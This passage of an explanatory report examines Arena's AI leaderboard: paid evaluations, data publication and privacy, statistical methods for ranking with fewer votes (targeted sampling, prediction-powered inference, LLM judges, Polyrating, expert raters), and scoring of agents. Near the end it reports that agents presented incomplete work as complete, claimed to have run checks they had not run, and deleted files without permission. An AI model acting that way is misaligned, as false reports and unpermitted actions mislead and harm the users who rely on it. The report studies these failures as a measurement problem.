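Arena's rule against stopping tests of public models also prevents a customer from suppressing a bad result. The other commitments are harder to verify. LMArena didn't define a "sizable portion", and its list of commitments doesn't include regular inspection by an outside auditor. Paying customers receive representative samples of the feedback to check their own results, which is more than the public gets for current models.

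There is no published evidence that payments have changed a score. The audit can't provide any, because its data end in April 2025, five months before the paid service began. An outsider could look for an effect by comparing the Arena scores of customers' models with the scores their results elsewhere would predict, before and after the customers signed up. That would require a list of customers and their sign-up dates.

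What outsiders can check matters more as Arena moves beyond measuring preferences. In October 2026 it released an Alignment Index, which ranks models on behaviour such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. Arena said in its funding announcement that the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in actual use, and that it was beginning to fill that role (quoted by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, 2026).

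### Why not publish everything?

Publishing the votes in full would give away much of what Arena sells. It would also let developers train on the questions. That would help them less on Arena than on a fixed test, since LMArena estimates that about 70% of each month's questions are fresh. But a model trained on old questions could still learn what kinds of answer users tend to like.

Keeping the questions secret mainly limits this kind of training to companies whose models already receive them. Publishing the questions after a delay of several months would reduce those companies' advantage, while revealing fewer of the questions users are about to ask than publishing them immediately would.

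Privacy is a stronger reason for caution. People mention names, medical problems and details of their work to chatbots. Arena uses software to remove personal information before it shares data, but the software can miss some. Voter codes would increase the risk, even without names, by linking each person's conversations. One conversation might mention the person's town, another their job and a third an illness, which together could be enough to identify them.

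Exact filter rules would also help cheats. Someone who knew how many unusual votes trigger Arena's check could stop just short of that number.

Arena could avoid most of these problems by publishing a table of battles without the text of the conversations. Each row would give the two models, the verdict, the date, and the lengths and formatting counts that style control uses. If the table also had a few columns for the corrections Arena has since added, outsiders could refit the current list and check the arithmetic behind every rank. Arena has published votes without the users' questions before, in the 1.9 million older records.

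Adding voter codes to the table would let researchers look for people who cast suspiciously many votes, but it could also expose which conversations came from the same person. An answer's exact length can be enough to identify it, so anyone could match the lengths in the table to the conversations Arena has already released, then use the codes to link one person's conversations. To prevent this, Arena would have to leave out the codes for those battles or give the complete record only to auditors who had agreed to keep it confidential. Those auditors could also check the filters, which can't be checked from a table containing only the votes that passed them.

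## Can a reliable ranking be had with fewer or better votes?

In LMSYS's 2024 tests, choosing matchups more cleverly reduced the number of votes needed to estimate models' scores by only about 5%. LLM judges can save more votes, but probably save the fewest when comparing the closely matched models at the top. Experts should make fewer mistakes than volunteers, but each of their votes costs far more.

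### Choosing which models meet

LMSYS designed a sampling rule that favours the matchups where one more vote should narrow the margin of error most. In the version that Sargent and colleagues tested, the chance of drawing a matchup is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} - \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n+1}}$$

where $p$ is one model's estimated share of the votes and $n$ is the number of battles so far. The first term is the current standard error and the second is the standard error after one more battle. An evenly matched pair with 100 battles is eight times as likely to come up as one with 400. A pair that splits its votes 90 to 10 is 0.6 times as likely to come up as an even pair with the same number of battles, because its results vary less.

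LMSYS tested the rule in a simulation based on 213,576 past votes. Estimating the win rates of all matchups to a set precision took 4,400 votes with the rule and 6,800 with random sampling. Estimating the models' scores took 16,400 votes with the rule and 17,200 with random sampling. The saving is smaller for scores because each score already combines results against many opponents, so it matters less which opponent a model is paired with next. The comparison for scores is more relevant to a leaderboard, which ranks models by score.

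Sampling helps more when it targets one question. Sargent and colleagues simulated 10,000 votes on ten models and checked how often the votes were enough to establish which model was best. Random matchups succeeded in 38% of the runs. The success rate was 52% with a rule that mostly chose matchups involving a model not yet confirmed or ruled out as the best. The other models get fewer votes under this rule, so their scores are less precise.

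Uneven sampling also requires weighting the battles, as Arena already does. In one simulation, 90% of battles were among the five leading models. Without weighting, the 90% confidence intervals for some pairs of models contained the true gap only 40% of the time. With weighting, the interval for every pair contained it at least 88% of the time.

Better matchups don't change the questions or the voters. If voters favour long answers, the platform will simply measure that bias with fewer votes.

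### Correcting a judge with human votes

An LLM judge can compare thousands of answers overnight. When LMSYS checked votes against experts, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 76% to 81% of battles, about as often as the voters did (73% to 83%).

But LLM judges have biases of their own. Arena reported in September 2026 that they prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do. The choice of judge can also change a ranking. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* gives an example from ArenaHard, where Gemini 2.5 had a win rate of 79% with one judge and 49% with another, enough to move it from second place to eighth.

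Prediction-powered inference uses a judge's verdicts without trusting them. It combines a small set of battles that people have voted on with a large set that only the judge has seen. The judge scores both sets, and the estimate of model A's share of the votes is

$$\hat p = \bar y + \lambda\,(\bar f_{\text{large}} - \bar f_{\text{small}})$$

Here $\bar y$ is A's share of the human votes, each $\bar f$ is A's share of the judge's verdicts in one set, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the judge's verdicts get.

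For example, suppose people vote on 1,000 battles and choose A in 57%. The judge chooses A in 62% of the same battles and in 60% of 20,000 others. The 1,000 battles therefore seem slightly more favorable to A than the others. With $\lambda$ at one half, the estimate falls from 57% to 56%.

The judge's bias cancels out. If the judge overrates A by 5 percentage points, it does so in both sets, so the difference between them stays the same. This works only if both sets are random samples of the same kinds of battle, so a set of coding questions can't correct a set of requests for stories.

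The saving depends on how well the judge predicts individual votes. If their correlation is $\rho$ and the judge scores far more battles than people do, the same precision takes only $1-\rho^2$ times as many human votes. For two evenly matched models, when everyone has to name a winner, $\rho$ is twice the rate of agreement minus one:

| Judge agrees with voter | Correlation | Human votes saved | Votes for a margin of ±10 points |
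|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0% | 4,600 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 4% | 4,400 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 16% | 3,900 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 25% | 3,500 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 36% | 2,900 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 64% | 1,700 |

*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* tested eight judges on Arena battles and found that they agreed with voters 72% to 78% of the time when both chose a winner. Agreement at that level would save roughly 20% to 30% of the votes. But agreement ranged from 53% when the judge rated the answers almost equal to 85% when it rated them far apart. Judges tended to rate strong models closer together, so the saving is probably lower when comparing those models.

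Disagreement among voters also limits the saving. If 75% of voters would choose the same answer in a typical battle, even a judge that always picked the majority's choice would agree with a random voter only 75% of the time. It could therefore save no more than a quarter of the votes.

Extra battles for the judge also cost money. At 8 cents for two answers, 20,000 battles cost $1,600 before any fee for the judge. With 75% agreement, they would save about 1,000 of the 4,600 votes needed for a margin of ±10 points. This would save money if each vote costs $50, but not if it costs $1.

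### Prediction-powered ranking on a live platform

Sargent and colleagues' PP-Rank extends the method to platforms that choose each matchup based on earlier votes. Like Arena, it gives more weight to battles whose matchups were less likely to be chosen, and it can give the judge a different weight $\lambda$ in each matchup. If the judge's verdicts are useless for some matchup, $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero there. With enough data, adding the judge should therefore not make the scores less precise overall.

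These guarantees rest on several assumptions:

- Questions come from a fixed mix, and each is independent of the earlier ones.
- Every matchup always has at least some minimum chance of being drawn.
- The rule for choosing matchups eventually settles down.
- The platform chooses the matchup without knowing how the user will vote.
- No model wins every battle against another.

Arena breaks at least the first two, because its question mix changes and retired models can no longer be drawn. Sargent and colleagues leave leaderboards with shifting preferences to future work.

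The main test of PP-Rank used real questions and answers from ten models, but with another AI model's preferences in place of human votes. With 10,000 of these votes and 30,000 extra questions for the judge, PP-Rank narrowed the confidence intervals by 19% on average. Narrowing them that much with votes alone would take about 50% more votes. PP-Rank put all ten models in the correct order in 36% of runs, compared with 29% without the judge. It also raised targeted sampling's success rate at finding the best model from 52% to 74%.

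Real savings may be smaller, because the simulated voter always gave the same verdict on the same two answers. People are less predictable.

A separate simulation used the judge to reduce the number of battles involving expensive models, with about the same precision. A perfect judge cut the cost of running the models by 53%. A judge whose predictions had a correlation of 0.71 with the true chances of winning cut it by 14%, and one with a correlation of 0.32 cut it by 2%.

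PP-Rank treats human votes as the standard, so if a judge notices an invented citation that voters tend to miss, the method counts the disagreement as the judge's error and corrects for it. A judge that checks facts is therefore more useful for providing a separate score, as in Arena's factuality ranking. The same applies to judges that operate an application before assessing it, like those in a November 2026 study by Arena.

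### Estimating a score before anyone votes

*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* estimates where a new model will rank before it has any votes. It uses a judge's verdicts on the new model, and old votes on other models to work out how wrong the judge tends to be.

The study used 55 models from Arena and eight judges, each of which scored about 25,000 battles. The judges graded every answer from 1 to 10 on six criteria, including factuality and clarity, and saw each pair in both orders. When the researchers turned these grades into plain wins, losses and ties, the models ranked in roughly the right order, but strong models scored too high and weak ones too low, with an average error of 45.9 points.

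A plain win hides how small the judge's preference was. The researchers therefore converted the difference in grades, $s$, into a chance of winning:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta s}}$$

They set $\beta$ from human votes on the other models. At $\beta = 0.5$, a lead of one grade gives a 62% chance of winning, and a lead of four gives 88%. This reduced the average error to 17.9 points but barely changed the ranking.

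The last step, conformal prediction, turns past errors into an interval. For each model that already has a human score, the researchers divided the judge's error by the estimated standard error of the judge-based score. If 90% of these errors are within four standard errors and a new model's standard error is 10 points, its interval is ±40 points. In 90% of cases, such an interval should contain the score voters would give, provided the judge's errors on the new model are similar to its errors on the old ones.

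The typical interval was 74 to 143 points wide, depending on the judge. The narrowest, about ±37 points, is what roughly 240 decisive human votes would give. Arena's top fifteen models spanned only 34 points in November 2026, so they would all fit inside that interval. The method can show whether a new model belongs near the top or in the middle, but not whether it is first or tenth.

The intervals also depend on recent human votes. When the researchers applied error margins from one set of Arena votes to a newer set, the 90% intervals contained the human score only 71% of the time. The figure was 82% on compar:IA's French votes. Recalculating the margins with votes from the new set raised both figures to about 94%. One judge, Qwen3-32B, changed its choice in 47% of the French battles when the two answers swapped places.

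Arena now does something similar on its own leaderboards with AutoEval, which launched on July 30, 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*. AutoEval uses a reward model trained on millions of Arena votes. It takes a past battle, replaces one answer with a new model's answer to the same question, and estimates which answer people would prefer. Arena says this produces a ranking in under an hour. It labels the scores "AutoEval" until enough people have voted.

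For AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on more than 40 models, including ones released after that date. The rank correlation with human votes was above 0.98. AutoEval chose the better of two models more than 90% of the time when they were over 10 points apart, and every time when they were over 15 points apart. Many neighbouring models at the top are closer than that. A reward model trained on votes also learns the voters' biases, and it might overrate a new style that a developer finds until people have voted on that style.

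Machine judging makes the question mix easier to control, because Arena can choose which questions AutoEval uses, whereas volunteers ask what they like. A machine judge could also compare a model from 2023 with a current one on today's questions, if someone can still run the old model.

Another approach is to have many models judge one another, so that no single judge's bias dominates. *Decentralized Arena* (2026) reports correlations of up to 97% with human judgments across 66 models. The method first estimates a new model's rough position and then refines it, which avoids comparing the model with every other one. But if most of the judges share a bias toward long answers, adding more judges won't remove that bias.

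### Borrowing evidence from other tasks

A model's overall score can help estimate its rating in a category with few votes. Polyrating, a system that Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev proposed in 2024, gives each model a general rating plus an adjustment for each task. The adjustment stays near zero unless the votes clearly support a larger one. The same calculation estimates biases such as a preference for longer answers. The researchers reported that Polyrating cut the cost of evaluating a new model by up to 41% and a new task by up to 77%, partly by using scores from existing tests.

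For example, Gemini 4 Carbon had a margin of ±25 points from 605 votes in one of Arena's small categories, compared with ±10 overall. If models' category scores typically differ from their overall scores by about 10 points, combining the two scores would reduce the category margin to about ±17. Reaching that margin with category votes alone would take more than twice as many votes.

Polyrating's combined estimate makes unusual strengths harder to see. If a model's true advantage in the category over its overall rating were 30 points, the estimate would show only about 13 until more votes arrived. Polyrating therefore suits a category where models perform much as they do elsewhere, but it may mislead someone looking for a model that is unusually strong in that category.

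### Paying for better votes

Platforms also differ in how they find their voters:

| Voters | Example | Cost of a vote | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open volunteers | Arena | No payment | Anyone who visits |
| Verified contributors | Scale AI's Showdown | No payment, but free access to models | People in Scale's labelling network |
| Paid participants | Prolific's HUMAINE | About £2.25 | Chosen groups in Britain and the US |
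| Experts | Surge AI's Antidote | Not published | Specialists with questions from their own experience |

All four companies sell evaluations, participants or data, so each has a reason to promote its own kind of voter. Arena has by far the most voters. In 2026 it reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes across all its leaderboards.

Paying to recruit voters through Prolific mainly gives researchers control over who votes, which helps them study whether younger and older people prefer different models. Payment doesn't necessarily make voters more accurate. Verified profiles also help with comparisons between groups, but knowing a voter's profession doesn't show that the voter checked the answer.

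Surge AI tries to solve that problem with Antidote, a leaderboard for everyday questions that it launched in 2026. The raters are experts who use questions from their own past, often ones whose outcome they already know. In one battle, a model answered a question about dopamine with links to real medical papers. The raters opened the links and found that the papers were unrelated to the model's claims.

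Using questions with known outcomes has an advantage over asking people to judge answers they can't yet test. But Surge AI's announcement doesn't report how often two raters agree, and testing its claim to identify answers that people would still be glad of a month later requires a follow-up study. Experts also often disagree, so expertise alone can't decide every battle.

Careful reading is also expensive. Surge AI says its raters sometimes spend hours on a single answer. If an expert charges $100 an hour and spends one hour on each battle, a margin of ±50 points takes 190 votes and costs $19,000. A margin of ±10 costs $460,000, and ±4 costs $2.9 million.

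Whether expert votes are worth their extra cost depends on the kind of mistakes they prevent. If volunteers' mistakes are equally common whichever model is better, collecting more volunteer votes is much cheaper than using experts. If the mistakes favour one model, a few hundred expert votes could reveal the bias.

The prediction-powered formula can also use volunteers' votes in place of the judge's, with expert votes as the standard. A platform could keep its volunteers and have experts judge a random sample of the battles the volunteers had already voted on. If volunteers agreed with experts 80% of the time, the number of expert votes needed would fall from 190 to about 120, at a cost of $12,000, and the result would reflect the experts' preferences.

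Removing careless voters takes even less effort, but it catches only some of them. LMSYS tested a filter that compares each person's votes with past votes on the same matchups, using 25 ordinary users and 25 bad users, whose questions were repetitive or meaningless. At its stricter setting, the filter flagged 13 of the bad users and one ordinary user. It can't detect people who make the same mistakes as everyone else, because their votes resemble the past votes.

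### Scoring agents on what happens during the work

For Arena's agent leaderboard, launched in June 2026, users give one anonymous model a job instead of comparing two answers. The job might be building a website or fixing a program, and the model works through it with tools like web search and a command line. Arena assigns the model at random and records what happens. In one week there were 160,480 tasks, of which 17.5% were writing code and 10.8% were research.

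By November, Arena was combining four measures with equal weight:

- Task completion, based on whether users confirm that the job is done.
- Praise versus complaint, based on what users write to the model.
- Steerability, which originally measured whether the model fixed a mistake after a correction and now also rewards needing fewer corrections.
- Bash reliability, which measures how often commands fail through the model's own fault.

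For each measure, Arena estimates how much better or worse the results are with a given model than with the average model:

$$\text{effect}_m = \bar y_m - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar y_k$$

Here $\bar y_m$ is model $m$'s average result and $K$ is the number of models. If users confirm success in 70% of one model's tasks and the average across models is 64%, the effect is 6 percentage points. Because models are assigned at random, the difference shouldn't come from easier tasks or kinder users. Arena also gives recent sessions more weight, since tasks change over time.

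This solves some of the problems with votes. Users judge work they actually wanted done, sometimes after hundreds of exchanges, so an appealing first paragraph should matter less. They also don't learn the model's name afterwards.

But the first three measures still depend on users' reactions, and users can approve broken work. Arena itself found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete. A user who doesn't notice may click to approve it and thank the model, which would raise two of its scores.

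Models can also affect who gives feedback. Suppose two models each complete 60 of 100 tasks, and half the users with successful tasks click a verdict. Among users with failed tasks, half click a verdict with the first model, but only a fifth do with the second, because most give up and leave. If Arena ignores tasks without a verdict, the first model's confirmed success rate is 60% and the second's is 79%. Random assignment can't prevent this, because the difference arises after the session has started.

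Arena has also revised its definitions. The original steerability score was based only on corrected mistakes, so a model that made ten mistakes and fixed nine would have scored better than one that made one mistake and didn't fix it. Arena changed this score in September 2026. In October it changed the command-line measure, which had left out sessions without errors and sometimes counted correct commands as failures. An LLM judge now decides which commands failed, so this measure depends on machine judgment too. A fifth measure from June, how often models tried to use tools that don't exist, is no longer in the index.

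The Alignment Index tracks problems that users may miss. Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions and found cases where agents deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't. These failures are better evidence than a user's thanks of whether an agent is safe to use, but they don't measure the quality of its finished work.

None of the remedies deals with all five faults:

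| Remedy | Chance error | Question mix | Disagreement between users | Wrong votes | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing matchups | Slightly reduced | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| LLM judge corrected by votes | Reduced if the judge predicts votes well | No effect | No effect | No effect | Helps if the judge is open |
| LLM judge alone | Replaced by the judge's own error | Can be fixed in advance | No effect | Often copied from voters | Helps if the judge is open |
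| Sharing evidence across tasks | Reduced in small categories | Makes separate rankings more precise | No effect | Helps only with measured biases | No effect |
| Sampled, paid voters | Depends on the budget | Can be set by the organiser | Visible between groups | Little effect | Depends on what is published |
| Experts | Large, because votes are few | Limited to their fields | No effect | Reduced | Depends on what is published |
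| Agents' recorded behaviour | Small with many sessions | Balanced among current models | No effect | Partly avoided | No effect |
| Repeated votes by one user | Uses up votes | No effect | Shows strength of preference | No effect | No effect |
| Style control | Slightly increased | No effect | No effect | Reduced for length and formatting | No effect |
| Publishing all battles without their text | No effect | Limited checks | Limited checks | No effect | Much reduced |
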